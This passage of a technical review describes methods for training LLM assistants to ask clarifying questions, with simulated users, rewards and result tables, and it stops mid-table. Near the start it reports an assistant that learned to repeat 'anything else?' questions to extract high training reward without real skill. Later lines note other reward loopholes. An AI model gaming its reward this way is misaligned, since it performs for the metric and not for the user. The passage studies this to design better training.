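Most projects restrict what the simulated user can say, so that it doesn't give away the whole goal in its first reply. M R and colleagues' simulated user answers in one or two casual sentences and never volunteers anything. If a question covers several things, the simulated user answers only the most relevant one. Without this rule, the assistant could ask about a dozen details at once without having to choose between them. If a question is open-ended, the simulated user replies, "Ask me about one specific thing."

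*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) shows what can happen without the rule about open-ended questions. Its standard simulated user was cooperative and was instructed to reveal information gradually. When the assistant asked whether the user had anything else to provide, the simulated user revealed the next part of the goal. The assistant soon learned to repeat such questions, which earned high rewards in training but didn't work on harder tasks that needed precise questions.

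The researchers therefore trained with a stricter simulated user and kept the cooperative one for testing. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) also trains with a strict simulated user, which reveals information only when asked precise, relevant questions. But this strict rule gives the assistant no incentive to ask "Anything else?", which a real person might answer with something important.

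*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), a benchmark, releases information more mechanically. Each hidden item has trigger keywords, and the simulated user reveals the item when a question matches those keywords in meaning. Otherwise it deflects the question without hinting at what is hidden. It reveals each item only once, so the assistant gains nothing by asking again.

Three projects stop the simulated user from inventing facts when the hidden goal doesn't contain an answer, but their rules teach the assistant different things about its question. M R and colleagues' simulated user says it has no preference, which leaves the assistant free to choose. The one in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification* says it doesn't remember, which suggests that there is a right answer and the assistant should look for it elsewhere. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*,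 the simulated user replies "That is irrelevant", which tells the assistant to drop the subject.

Andukuri and colleagues have no such rule. Their simulated user must keep its replies under three sentences and never answer the original request itself, but its instructions encourage it to come up with creative answers. This helps explain why Zara had a different job in each conversation.

The hidden goal in Zhang and colleagues' method is the answer itself, which creates another difficulty. A real user who asks where the Games were held doesn't know the answer, but GPT-4, which plays the user, has "Olympia" in its instructions. GPT-4 has to indicate which meaning the user intended without giving the answer away, and a program removes any reply that contains the answer. A removed reply counts as a failure for the assistant, so the assistant can't offer "Olympia or Athens?" and let the simulated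 user pick.

GPT-4 simulates the users only during testing. Training uses a smaller model, partly to save money and partly to keep the assistant from adapting to the habits of one simulated user.

### Prompts and fixed rules

M R and colleagues put all their rules in a prompt. For each question, a language model has to decide whether the question is specific, find the matching detail and write a reply, all in a single call. The model can break any of the rules, and some of its replies reveal more than one hidden detail.

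*IntentRL* leaves less to the simulated user's model by first checking each of the assistant's questions with a separate program. The program uses an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It marks a question as a repeat if its similarity to the earlier conversation is above 0.92, and as irrelevant if its similarity to the hidden intents is below 0.8. Gemini 3 Pro writes a reply based on the intents only if the question passes both tests.

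With fixed thresholds, the same question at the same point in a conversation always gets the same verdict. The simulated user can also object to a bad question, for example by saying that it isn't important, and the assistant can learn to change its approach. By contrast, M R and colleagues' prompt has no rule that the simulated user should object when the assistant repeats a question.

However, similarity in meaning is only a rough measure of whether a question is useful. "Should the report cover European firms?" and "Should the report cover Asian firms?" are close in meaning, but the second isn't a repeat. A good question could also fall below the relevance threshold because it uses unfamiliar words. None of the ablations in *IntentRL* changes the simulated user, so they don't show whether the fixed rules train a better assistant than a prompt alone would.

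### A complete and fixed goal

Nearly all these methods assume that the user has a complete goal before the conversation starts. That was true of the people who wrote the source material, since DOCCI's annotators were looking at a photograph and the professionals behind DOLOMITES were describing work they knew well. But someone who asks for a new picture may not have thought about the sky, for example, and may decide how it should look only when the assistant asks.

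Even the description of a photograph leaves out some of what the photograph shows. M R and colleagues' simulated user says it has no preference about those details, but someone who wanted exactly that picture would care about them.

Most of the methods also assume that the goal stays the same. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Before each message, the program updates a record of the simulated user's state. Entries such as values and background change slowly, while entries such as mood and current concerns can change at every turn, partly in response to what the assistant just said.

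Wang and colleagues simulate users whose state changes during the conversation, so a checklist written beforehand can't score the assistant. Instead, they have a second model that sees the user's current state write the assistant's replies, then fine-tune the assistant on those replies. Because the second model already sees the state, it has little reason to ask about it.

Users can also be wrong about what the assistant will do. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a customer who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. Instead, the chatbot pays at once from the customer's current account, which triggers overdraft fees.

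Sikes and Sreedharan recreate this kind of misunderstanding in 500 planning problems, such as stacking blocks in a certain order. They remove between one and five conditions from the goal the system receives. They also add two to four false facts to the user's picture of the starting situation, so the user expects a plan that wouldn't work. They test models on these problems by prompting, without training them. In the bank example, asking whether anything is missing from the request might not help, because the customer thinks it is complete. The chatbot would do better to ask how the customer expects it to pay.

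## How can a question be judged by the answer it leads to?

Much of chat assistants' behaviour comes from preference training in which a rater picks the better of two possible next replies. Suppose someone asks for a dinner suggestion, and one reply is a complete recipe for beef stew while the other asks, "Do you eat meat?" The question looks like a delay next to the finished recipe, and the rater never sees the risotto recipe that a vegetarian would have got one turn later.

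Several groups have therefore moved the rating to the end of the conversation, with a simulated user supplying the turns in between.

### What a rating of one reply leaves out

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, describe the problem as a gap between two objectives. A user with goal $\theta$ who makes request $x$ cares about the whole conversation, so the best assistant would maximise

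$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(\theta, x, a_1, y_1, a_2, y_2, \ldots)\right],$$

where $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ are the assistant's replies and $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ are the user's. Training on ratings of single replies maximises something much shorter:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{raters}}\left[U(\theta, x, a_1)\right].$$

A rating of the first reply alone leaves out everything that happens afterward. In the dinner example with equal numbers of vegetarians and meat eaters, the compromise dish scores 0.6 immediately. The question scores 0 at first, then 0.9 once the user has replied and the assistant has suggested a dish. Rating only the first reply therefore compares 0.6 with 0 instead of with 0.9. Raters may also judge by a different goal from the user's, because they have to imagine what the user wanted, and a rater who eats meat may see nothing wrong with stew.

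Herlihy and colleagues measured this delay by having GPT-4 recommend films to a simulated user with up to four requirements. When GPT-4 began with a few questions, it scored nothing on the first turn, but its recommendations after the user replied met more of the requirements than those it gave when it answered immediately. The advantage was largest when the request mentioned at most one requirement. Without special instructions, GPT-4 answered such requests directly far more often than it asked questions. Herlihy and colleagues suspect that the ratings used in its training caused this, but they could not check because the model is closed.

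*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) tested how training affects when a model asks questions. Mistral 7B, a small open model, wrote the supporter's turns in 100 recorded conversations about emotional problems, and the researchers compared where it asked questions with where the human supporter had. Supervised fine-tuning had no clear effect on this agreement. During the preference training that followed, agreement on clarifying questions tended to fall as training went on (correlation −0.78). Questions were also less common in the preferred replies in the preference data (13.8%) than in the rejected ones (18.4%).

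That count includes every kind of question, and the dataset was synthetic, but models that other researchers had trained on human ratings showed a similar loss of agreement. The evidence is mainly that the model got worse at asking where a person would have asked. There is less evidence that preference training made it ask less often. Mistral wrote clarifying questions in about 0.5% of its turns before preference training and 0.9% after, compared with 3% for the human supporters, and these rates are too low to show a drop.

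These models were from 2023, but *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in newer ones. In logs of real conversations with OpenAI's models, the assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns and users in 6% of theirs, while 45% of the assistants' turns contained more than the user had reasonably asked for. The researchers then gave GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models real opening messages that seemed to call for a clarifying or follow-up question. The models asked a suitable one about 2% of the time. However, a trained predictor had picked the messages, and some of them, such as "What causes tailbone pain?", have a reasonable direct answer.

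By July 2026 the evidence was more mixed. The benchmark *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) rewards a model for finding out what the user means and penalises long conversations. K2-Think V2 often found the right meaning but took so many turns that its overall score was strongly negative. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older GPT-4.1 scored highest, and GPT-4.1 came close to the maximum. So it is no longer safe to say that language models in general ask too few questions. The argument about ratings still applies to any training that scores one reply at a time.

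A coding example in *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) shows that scoring single replies more strictly wouldn't reward a useful question. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A is a complete program that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. Reply B asks which splitting method the user wants and how to handle errors. A language model rating the replies for helpfulness preferred A. A measure of code correctness gave both zero, since A's program was wrong and B had no program. B scored well ahead of A only when the researchers simulated the next two or three turns and scored the result.

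Wu and colleagues also trained models on each kind of score, using a document-writing task. Models trained on scores that accounted for later turns produced documents closer to the user's target, with less text for the user to read, than models trained on scores of the immediate reply.

### Preferences that wait for the user's reply

Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to factual questions, whose final answers are easy to check. They call their labels double-turn preferences because each label depends on the assistant's second turn as well as its first.

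Each simulated user expects a different answer to the same search query. A model that has already learned to write clarifying questions produces six candidates for the query. A second model plays each user in turn and replies to each candidate. A third model reads the query, the question and the reply, then gives a final answer. With $k$ users, where $g_i$ is the answer that user $i$ expects and $\hat{g}_i$ is the one that user gets, the score of a question $q$ is

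$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{g}_i = g_i\right].$$

The term in the sum is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, so the score is the share of users who get what they expected. A direct answer is scored the same way, except that every user gets the same answer. If a direct answer ties with a question, the direct answer counts as better because it saves the user a turn. The better reply in each pair is labeled as preferred, and the model is trained on these pairs with ordinary preference training.

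For example, three users might ask "who won wimbledon in 2012". One means the men's singles and expects Roger Federer, another means the women's singles and expects Serena Williams, and a third means the men's doubles and expects Jonathan Marray and Frederik Nielsen.

| First reply | User expecting Federer | User expecting Williams | User expecting Marray and Nielsen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
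| "Roger Federer" | right | wrong | wrong | 1/3 |
| "The men's or the women's event?" | "Men's": gets Federer, right | "Women's": gets Williams, right | "Men's": gets Federer, wrong | 2/3 |
| "Which event do you mean?" | "Men's singles": right | "Women's singles": right | "Men's doubles": right | 3/3 |

Here, "Roger Federer" ranks below both clarifying questions, and the question about the men's or women's event ranks below the more open one. A rater who assumed the query was about the men's singles would have given "Roger Federer" full marks.

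The score depends on both the question and the model that answers. If that model can't name the doubles winners, both questions score 2/3. If Federer is the only winner it can name, both score 1/3 and tie with the direct answer, which then becomes the preferred response. The training therefore doesn't reward a question if the model can't use the user's answer to it.

In the main experiment every trained model has to ask, so the pairs contain only questions. (The tie rule matters for another version, which can choose between asking and answering.) Zhang and colleagues measure F1, which is high when a system gives most of the expected answers and few others. They hold the asking models to a stricter standard, because each answer must also go to the user who expected it. These are the overall scores out of 100:

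| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Fine-tuned to ask questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Then preference training with a single-reply reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Then preference training with matched final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Fine-tuning on example questions already helps a good deal here. GPT-4 wrote the questions from a list of possible answers without knowing which one a particular user wanted, so it had a reason to ask, which a demonstrator who knew the user's goal would lack.

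The next two rows use the same candidate questions and differ only in how the researchers ranked them. The single-reply ranking came from Starling, a reward model trained on more than 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. It helped Llama 2, made little difference to Gemma and slightly hurt Llama 3. Ranking by matching the final answers scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than Starling's ranking. This shows that Starling is poor at choosing among questions, but it doesn't test whether Starling prefers answers to questions, because the pairs contained no direct answers. Matching also had an advantage because it used answers from the same kind of data as the test, while Starling was a general-purpose model.

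Scores improved about as much on queries with only one expected answer as on ambiguous ones. For Llama 2, preference training with matched answers raised the score from 31.0 to 38.3 on single-answer queries and from 21.6 to 28.2 on ambiguous ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the query is clear. The improvement may also come from hints given by the simulated user. The filter removes replies that contain the answer, but a reply that mentions the right decade or country would get through.

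Training on questions built from a language model's sampled answers helped, even though some of those answers were wrong. Llama 2 scored 25.9 after preference training with questions built only from annotators' answers, 28.3 with questions built only from sampled answers, and 32.8 with both, although using both also doubled the number of examples. The order was the same for the other two models, but the gaps were smaller.

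All these results come from pairs of models, one that asks and one that answers. When Zhang and colleagues merged each pair into a single model, the scores fell to 28.7 for Llama 2, 34.6 for Llama 3 and 31.4 for Gemma.

### Scoring a conversation against a reference answer

Exact matching works when the right answer is a name or a number, but two good replies to "What must I do to prepare for a job interview?" will almost never match word for word. For requests like this, Andukuri and colleagues' STaR-GATE method measures how probable a reference answer becomes after the conversation.

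Their name for the assistant in training is the questioner, and they use Mistral 7B. The simulated user, or roleplayer, is the larger Mixtral 8x7B. GPT-4, which writes the reference answers, is the oracle. For request $t_i$ and persona $u_j$, let $g_{ij}$ be the reference answer and $s_{ij}$ a conversation between the assistant and the simulated user. The objective is to maximise

$$J = \sum_{i,j} \mathbb{E}_{s_{ij}}\left[\log p_{\text{base}}(g_{ij} \mid t_i, s_{ij})\right].$$

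Here $p_{\text{base}}$ is the probability that the untrained assistant assigns to the reference answer when its prompt contains the request and the conversation. A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and the log-probability of a text is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities.

Suppose the reference answer is just "mushroom risotto". Given only the request for a dinner, the untrained assistant might give "mushroom" a probability of 0.1 and "risotto" a probability of 0.5 after it. The whole answer has a probability of 0.05 and a log-probability of about −3.0. If the user has said they are vegetarian, "mushroom" might rise to 0.5, which raises the answer's probability to 0.25 and its log-probability to about −1.4. A conversation about cutlery would leave the log-probability near −3.0, so the conversation about diet scores higher.

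In each round of training, the current assistant holds ten conversations for every pairing of request and persona in one training group. This produces 125,000 conversations of up to three turns each. The researchers keep the best of each ten, and the current assistant writes a final answer to it. The researchers then fine-tune the untrained assistant on the kept questions and answers. The newly trained assistant holds the conversations for the next round, which uses the other group of requests and personas. Because fine-tuning always restarts from the untrained assistant, one round improves the next only by providing better conversations.

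During fine-tuning, the assistant reads the simulated user's replies, but the researchers mask them in the loss so that it doesn't learn to write them.

After two rounds, GPT-4 chose the trained assistant's final answer over the untrained assistant's 72% of the time. Each assistant based its answer on its own conversation. Each win rate comes from about 300 comparisons, so its margin of error is roughly five percentage points.

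The training data had to include final answers as well as questions. When Andukuri and colleagues fine-tuned on the questions alone, the win rate fell over the training rounds because the assistant lost the ability to answer and tended to keep asking questions. Its conversations still made the reference answers nearly as probable as the full method's conversations did. The untrained model calculates this probability score, so the score doesn't measure whether the trained model can still answer.

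A further test suggests that better questions account for only part of the 72%. The researchers gave the trained assistant's conversations to the untrained model and had it write the answers. Its win rate over its own earlier answers reached 57% after two rounds but fell back to 50% after three, so the questions alone brought a small gain that did not last. Much of the rest seems to come from the trained assistant learning to use what the simulated user told it.

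The assistant did somewhat worse with simulated users that weren't used in its training. With Mistral 7B playing the user, the win rate was 65% after two rounds, and with Gemma 7B it peaked at 62% after one. Part of the drop may be because the smaller models played the user less well. Given the margins of error, the difference between 72% and 65% could also be due to chance.

GPT-4 is much stronger than the models it helps to train here, so the assistant might be benefiting from GPT-4's greater knowledge. Andukuri and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B as both the assistant and the simulated user. After one round, the win rate was 66% when GPT-4 was the oracle, which writes the reference answers, and 65% when Llama 3 8B wrote them instead. The oracle's main advantage is apparently that it can see the persona. This lets it demonstrate well-informed answers, but the usual method uses those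 answers only to decide which conversations to keep.

### Learning from the worst conversation as well

STaR-GATE keeps only the best of every ten conversations and discards the ones that would show the assistant what to avoid. *TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2026) also keeps the worst of the ten, chosen by the same log-probability score. It first fine-tunes the assistant on the best conversation, as STaR-GATE does. Preference training then raises the probability of the questions from the best conversation relative to those from the worst.

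They do the same for the final answers, with the one that followed the best conversation as the preferred reply. A separate weight $\lambda$ sets how much the answers count:

$$L = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\, L_{\text{questions}} + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\, L_{\text{answers}}.$$

Here $L$ is the training loss. Dou and Liu use $\lambda = 2$, so the answers count twice as much as the questions. The exact value doesn't matter much. In a test after one round, the win rate was 78.7% with $\lambda = 2$, 77.7% with equal weights and 75.6% with $\lambda = 6$.

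They also changed the test. A language model that compares two answers may favour one because of where it appears, and Andukuri and colleagues dealt with this by putting the answers in random order. Dou and Liu ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. For a STaR-GATE assistant built on Mistral 7B, GPT-4 preferred the trained assistant's answer 82% of the time when it came first and 66% when it came second. These are the averages over both orders:

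| Training | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| STaR-GATE | 73.8% | 77.8% |
| Preference training without fine-tuning first | 61.3% | 56.6% |
| TO-GATE | 83.2% | 81.5% |

Learning from bad conversations evidently doesn't help much without the fine-tuning step, since preference training alone did worse than STaR-GATE, which learns only from good examples. Dou and Liu attribute this to noise in the automatically generated conversations and think fine-tuning first gives the assistant a better start.

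TO-GATE beats STaR-GATE by 9.3 percentage points with Mistral but only 3.7 with Gemma. In the Mistral version, removing the contrast between good and bad questions lowered the win rate to 77.5%, while removing the separate treatment of the final answers lowered it to 81.0%. The contrast between questions therefore seems to matter more, though the difference is small for a test of this kind.

As in STaR-GATE, GPT-4 both writes the reference answers and judges the results, and no real users take part. A longer version of the paper, *TO-GATE* (2025), acknowledges that eliciting preferences from real people could differ from eliciting them in simulation.

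### Likelihood or a matching answer?

Matching and likelihood (the probability of the expected answer) can rank the same questions differently. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 10% before the conversation and a wrong one has 80%, and a question changes these to 40% and 50%. The question scores well on likelihood because the right answer is now four times as probable, but it doesn't improve matching, because a model that gives its most probable answer would still give the wrong one.

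Matching better measures whether the user gets the right answer, but likelihood can be more useful in training, especially early on. If all ten conversations end in a wrong answer, matching gives them all zero, while likelihood still shows which one made the right answer most probable.

Zhang and colleagues ranked the same candidate questions by likelihood and by matching. Likelihood gave an F1 of 27.2 for Llama 2, 35.9 for Llama 3 and 31.5 for Gemma, which was 5.6, 0.6 and 2.4 points lower than matching. For Llama 2, likelihood also did worse than the single-reply reward model. Matching should have an advantage on these queries because the expected answers are a few words long, so the result may not carry over to requests for advice or recipes.

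Another weakness of likelihood is that, with a long reference answer, it rewards anything that makes the tone and incidental details easier to predict, as well as the advice. Andukuri and colleagues ran a control in which the simulated user answered the assistant's questions as the wrong person. These conversations also made the reference answers more probable as training went on, although by much less than conversations with the right person. The researchers point out that the personas overlap. For example, a bistro owner's replies might help to predict an answer meant for a retired criminal profiler who likes to cook. Whatever the cause, some of the rise in likelihood does not come from learning about the particular user.

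Dou and Liu found that after the second round of training, their assistant's questions continued to make the reference answers more probable, but its own final answers did not keep improving correspondingly.

M R and colleagues' checklist falls between the two. It scores what the assistant wrote and gives partial credit, for example when an answer recovers five of eight hidden details. But someone has to break the goal into checkable details first, which is easier for a photograph than for career advice.

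None of these scores shows which question in a conversation deserves the credit. If the best of ten conversations contains one useful question and one pointless one, STaR-GATE trains the assistant on both. Li and colleagues make this criticism, and they address it by rewarding each question according to how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer, as well as rewarding the final answer. On questions about financial tables, their 7B model reached an F1 of 0.795 with both rewards and 0.744 with only the final-answer reward. In the conversations where the model asked a question, the figures were 0.768 and 0.700.

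Like Andukuri and colleagues, they calculate the likelihood with a fixed copy of the model. When they used the model being trained instead, F1 fell to 0.607 and the model asked about far fewer of the ambiguous requests. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the drop is large. The drop fits their explanation that a score calculated by the model being trained shifts as the model changes, so the same question can earn a different reward from one step to the next.

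## How does reinforcement learning reward useful questions?

STaR-GATE and TO-GATE train on the best or worst of ten conversations. Reinforcement learning trains on every conversation, and a reward determines how much more or less likely the assistant becomes to write the same things again. The reward can depend on the final result, in which case all the questions in a conversation share it, or on the information each question drew from the user.

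### One reward for the whole conversation

M R and colleagues reward the final result. The reward $r$ is the share of hidden details that the judge finds in the assistant's final description, so recovering two of five details earns 0.4. During training, the assistant (Qwen3-8B) asks one question per hidden detail, but it doesn't know in advance how many that will be. It holds $g = 32$ conversations about each request, and the training algorithm compares each conversation with the group's average:

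$$A_j = r_j - \frac{1}{g}\sum_{i=1}^{g} r_i.$$

The difference $A_j$ is the advantage of conversation $j$. A smaller group of four conversations, about a request with five hidden details, might look like this:

| Conversation | Details recovered | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | +0.35 |

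The average reward is 0.45. Training makes everything the assistant wrote in conversation 4 more likely, including its private reasoning, and everything it wrote in conversation 1 less likely. Conversations 2 and 3 also become slightly less likely, even though each recovered two details, because their rewards were below the average for the same request.

Subtracting the average also removes most of the credit for easy guesses. If the assistant could guess one more detail in all four conversations, every reward and the average would rise by 0.2, so the advantages wouldn't change.

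This is a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which several of the projects below also use. Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, so a group with tiny reward differences counts as much as one with large differences. M R and colleagues leave out this division.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need to score each question separately, because the values of successive questions add up to the total gain over the conversation. Suppose the assistant's expected recovery of the user's hidden goal is 0.15 at the start and 0.35, 0.35 and 0.75 after the first, second and third questions. The questions are then worth 0.20, 0 and 0.40, which add up to 0.60, the overall increase from 0.15 to 0.75. The second question has no value by itself, but the assistant may have needed its answer to think of the third, and a reward for the final result credits both.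 A good question still earns no reward if the assistant leaves the user's answer out of its description.

In a test on 78 new descriptions, with a simulated user who answered every question, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained assistant recovered 78.2%. Images generated from the trained assistant's descriptions were also closer to the original photographs.

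The gain from training depends on asking questions. To test whether the assistant had become better at guessing, M R and colleagues had both versions write their descriptions without asking anything. The untrained assistant recovered 14.8% of the details and the trained one 13.6%. Asking the same number of questions added about 13 percentage points before training and 65 after it.

This control doesn't separate better questions from better use of the replies, because training changed both. Depending on the set-up, the trained assistants' questions were also 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained assistant's, and the simulated user's replies were 7 to 10 words longer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from covering more in each exchange.

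M R and colleagues also trained a version with an impatient simulated user, who could stop answering at any point. They expected this version to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. When they tested both versions with impatient users, the one trained with an impatient user recovered 65.9% of the details, while the one trained with patient users recovered 69.1%. This may be because the reward counts every detail equally, so the model gains less by asking about the important ones early.

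### Which question earned the reward?

A reward for the final result gives useful and pointless questions in the same conversation equal credit, which is also a weakness of STaR-GATE's choice of the best conversation. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mistake also gets the same credit as its later repair.

Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The assistant can still learn, because pointless questions use up turns and so should appear more often in conversations that score badly. Over many conversations, training discourages these questions more than it encourages them. But the assistant may need a lot of conversations to learn this, and the problem gets worse as conversations get longer. M R and colleagues use 256 conversations for each update, 32 for each of eight requests.

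A final reward that can only be 0 or 1, as in Zhao and colleagues' tasks, creates another difficulty. If every conversation in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the assistant learns nothing from that group, even if some conversations came much closer to succeeding than others. M R and colleagues' partial scores make this less likely.

### Rewarding hidden information

Huang and colleagues had practical reasons not to reward the final document. Their documents typically run to more than 500 tokens (words or parts of words), and the reference requirements don't list everything a good document could contain. Useful questions are also rare early in training, so scoring whole documents would give the assistant little to learn from.

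Training rewards each question. The model playing the user gets the hidden information as a list of numbered sentences and names the ones it would use to answer. The question earns a reward of 1 if the answer draws on any hidden sentence and 0 otherwise. For the maths plan, a question about whether to include quizzes would earn 1, since the hidden requirements mention pop-up quizzes. A question about the curriculum, which the request already gives, would earn 0.

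Huang and colleagues used these rewards to train Qwen-2.5-7B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network to predict the reward and compares the actual reward with that prediction. GPT-4o again wrote all the final documents.

The documents scored 0.65 after this training, compared with 0.50 when the untrained model asked the questions and 0.51 when GPT-4o did. The gain was large in the humanities (0.45 to 0.71) and social science (0.65 to 0.83) but small in technology (0.48 to 0.53). Since the reward never depended on the finished document, the assistant can't have earned it by learning what the judge of those documents scores highly.

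Under this rule, the reward doesn't depend on how important the hidden information is or how much of it the answer uses. A question about a minor formatting preference gets the same reward as one about the main requirement, and an answer that draws on one hidden sentence gets the same reward as one that draws on ten. The rule also doesn't penalize asking about the same sentence twice.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* uses a reward that can take any value. It trains a small model, called a clarifier, to help a larger model that carries out tasks such as changing an order in a shop's database. After the larger model uses a tool, the clarifier either asks the user a question or decides that none is needed. Let $G$ be the text of the user's goal, $L$ its length in tokens and $x$ the conversation so far. The reward for a question $q$ with reply $y$ is

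$$R = \frac{1}{L}\log P(G \mid x, q, y) - \frac{1}{L}\log P(G \mid x).$$

The reward is how much the exchange raises the goal's log-probability, divided by the number of tokens in the goal. In the earlier example, a question about diet raised the log-probability of "mushroom risotto" from −3.0 to −1.4. If that text were the goal and each word were one token, the question's reward would be 1.6 / 2 = 0.8. A question about cutlery would get a reward of about 0. Not asking gets exactly 0, and an exchange that makes the goal less probable gets a negative reward.

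Dividing by length stops long goals from producing larger rewards just because they are longer. But a detail's weight still depends on how many words describe it and how hard those words were to predict, not on how much the detail affects the result. Learning a customer's long instructions for where to leave a parcel could earn more reward than learning the single word that shows whether they want a refund or an exchange. Vague questions can also earn high rewards if the simulated user is too helpful, so the paper trains with a strict one.

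The researchers trained a clarifier with 1.7 billion parameters on retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. They tested it on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with Qwen3-8B doing the work:

| Clarifier | Tasks completed (average of the two domains) | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained with a judge's ratings of the questions | 13.2% | 2.9 |
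| Trained with information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |

The gain over having no clarifier is about two retail tasks and one or two airline tasks. A much larger gain was unlikely, since Qwen3-8B completed only 18.0% of the tasks even when given the user's full goal at the start. Across five models that carried out the tasks, the trained clarifier raised the average completion rate from 23.6% to 27.3%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the five, it did about as well as an untrained clarifier almost five times its size (39.7% and 39.6%) but asked far fewer questions.

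Rewarding only the first term of the formula, the probability of the goal after the exchange, lowered the average to 12.8%. The researchers take this as evidence that measuring the change in probability matters, but the result is hard to explain. Their algorithm compares candidate questions for the same conversation, and the second term is the same for all of them, so it should cancel out when the algorithm subtracts the group's average. The difference may come from how each version scored a decision not to ask, or from chance.

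The model being trained also calculates the probabilities. Li and colleagues got much worse results with this arrangement than with a fixed copy, whereas *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification* reports that its reward rose steadily. The results might differ because Li and colleagues' model also had to give the final answer, while the clarifier only asks questions.

The two rewards also use slightly different comparisons. Li and colleagues compare the conversation with a copy that lacks only the user's reply, so the assistant can't earn a reward by putting a correct guess into its question. The clarifier's reward uses a comparison that leaves out both the question and the reply, so such a guess could earn something.

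### Training a research assistant

A question-level reward can also specify what the assistant should ask about next. *IntentRL* trains Qwen2.5-7B to question a user before another system spends perhaps half an hour on a research report. Each training conversation follows one path through the project's branching set of questions, so the researchers know which hidden goals the assistant could sensibly ask about at each point and use them as targets for its next question.

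The assistant's question earns

$$R = 2 \times \text{similarity} + \text{format},$$

where the similarity is between the question and the closest target, as measured by an embedding model. The format score is 1 for asking one thing, 0.5 for asking two and 0 for asking more, so the best possible reward is 3.

The training has two stages. In the first, the assistant reads part of a conversation written by a language model, writes the next question and gets a reward for it. These conversations contain no bad questions, so the assistant never has to deal with the consequences of one. The assistant trained this way tended to repeat itself and to handle users' feedback badly.

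In the second stage, the researchers let that assistant talk to the simulated user and add the resulting turns to the training data. They then train a fresh copy of the original model on the combined data, with penalties for repeated or irrelevant questions. The penalty is −3 for the first repeated question that asks only one thing and −7 for the second.

In *IntentRL*'s tests with nine questions per conversation, the assistant had a precision of 36.4% and a recall of 27.5%. The best of the other methods tested reached 21.1% and 18.5%, and the questions built into OpenAI's research product reached 11.3% and 7.0%. Precision normally means the share of questions that match a hidden goal, and recall means the share of hidden goals that the questions cover. *IntentRL* defines them the other way round, but its discussion of longer conversations fits the usual meanings.

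Removing parts of the method lowered precision considerably:

| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 36.4% | 27.5% |
| Without the second stage | 22.9% | 20.3% |
| Without the first stage | 16.2% | 16.0% |
| Without penalties | 12.7% | 15.8% |
| With a judge's score instead of similarity | 3.6% | 5.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning with the same two stages produced better questions than reinforcement learning when the assistant continued prewritten conversations, but worse ones when it talked to the simulated user.

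The research reports improved too. On DeepResearch Bench, which grades reports against rubrics, the overall score rose from 39.4 to 43.7 with Qwen's research system and from 36.6 to 44.9 with OpenAI's. These tests favour asking questions because the simulated user's hidden goals came partly from the rubrics used to grade the reports. All the trained questioners had this advantage, so it doesn't explain why *IntentRL* did better than the others. On Rigorous Bench, a second set of research tasks, the gain with Qwen's system was much smaller (53.4 to 55.2), and CollabLLM's questions led to slightly better reports than *IntentRL*'s with two of the four research systems.

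### Rewarding a reply for what happens next

The rewards for hidden information depend on what a question brings out immediately. Wu and colleagues instead estimate how each reply affects the rest of the conversation. Their method, CollabLLM, takes the conversation up to a given reply, simulates several ways it could continue and averages the scores of the results:

$$\text{reward} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{success} - \min(\lambda \times \text{tokens},\, 1) + \text{interactivity}\right].$$

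Success measures how well the result serves the hidden goal, for example whether a program passes its tests. The second term is a penalty that grows with the amount of text at a rate set by $\lambda$, up to a maximum of 1. A judge scores interactivity, meaning how well the assistant engages the user, from 0 to 1.

This partly solves the credit problem. Two possible replies at the same point in a conversation share everything that came before, so a difference between their average scores must come from the replies or from chance in the simulations. The method takes a lot of computation because scoring one reply requires simulating several partial conversations. Wu and colleagues therefore limit how far ahead they simulate, and found that two turns gave a good balance between performance and computation.

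Llama-3.1-8B was trained with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user, both with PPO and with preference training on pairs of replies ranked by this reward. In online preference training, the model keeps producing new pairs as it learns.

| Training | Documents (similarity to target) | Code (tests passed) | Maths (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
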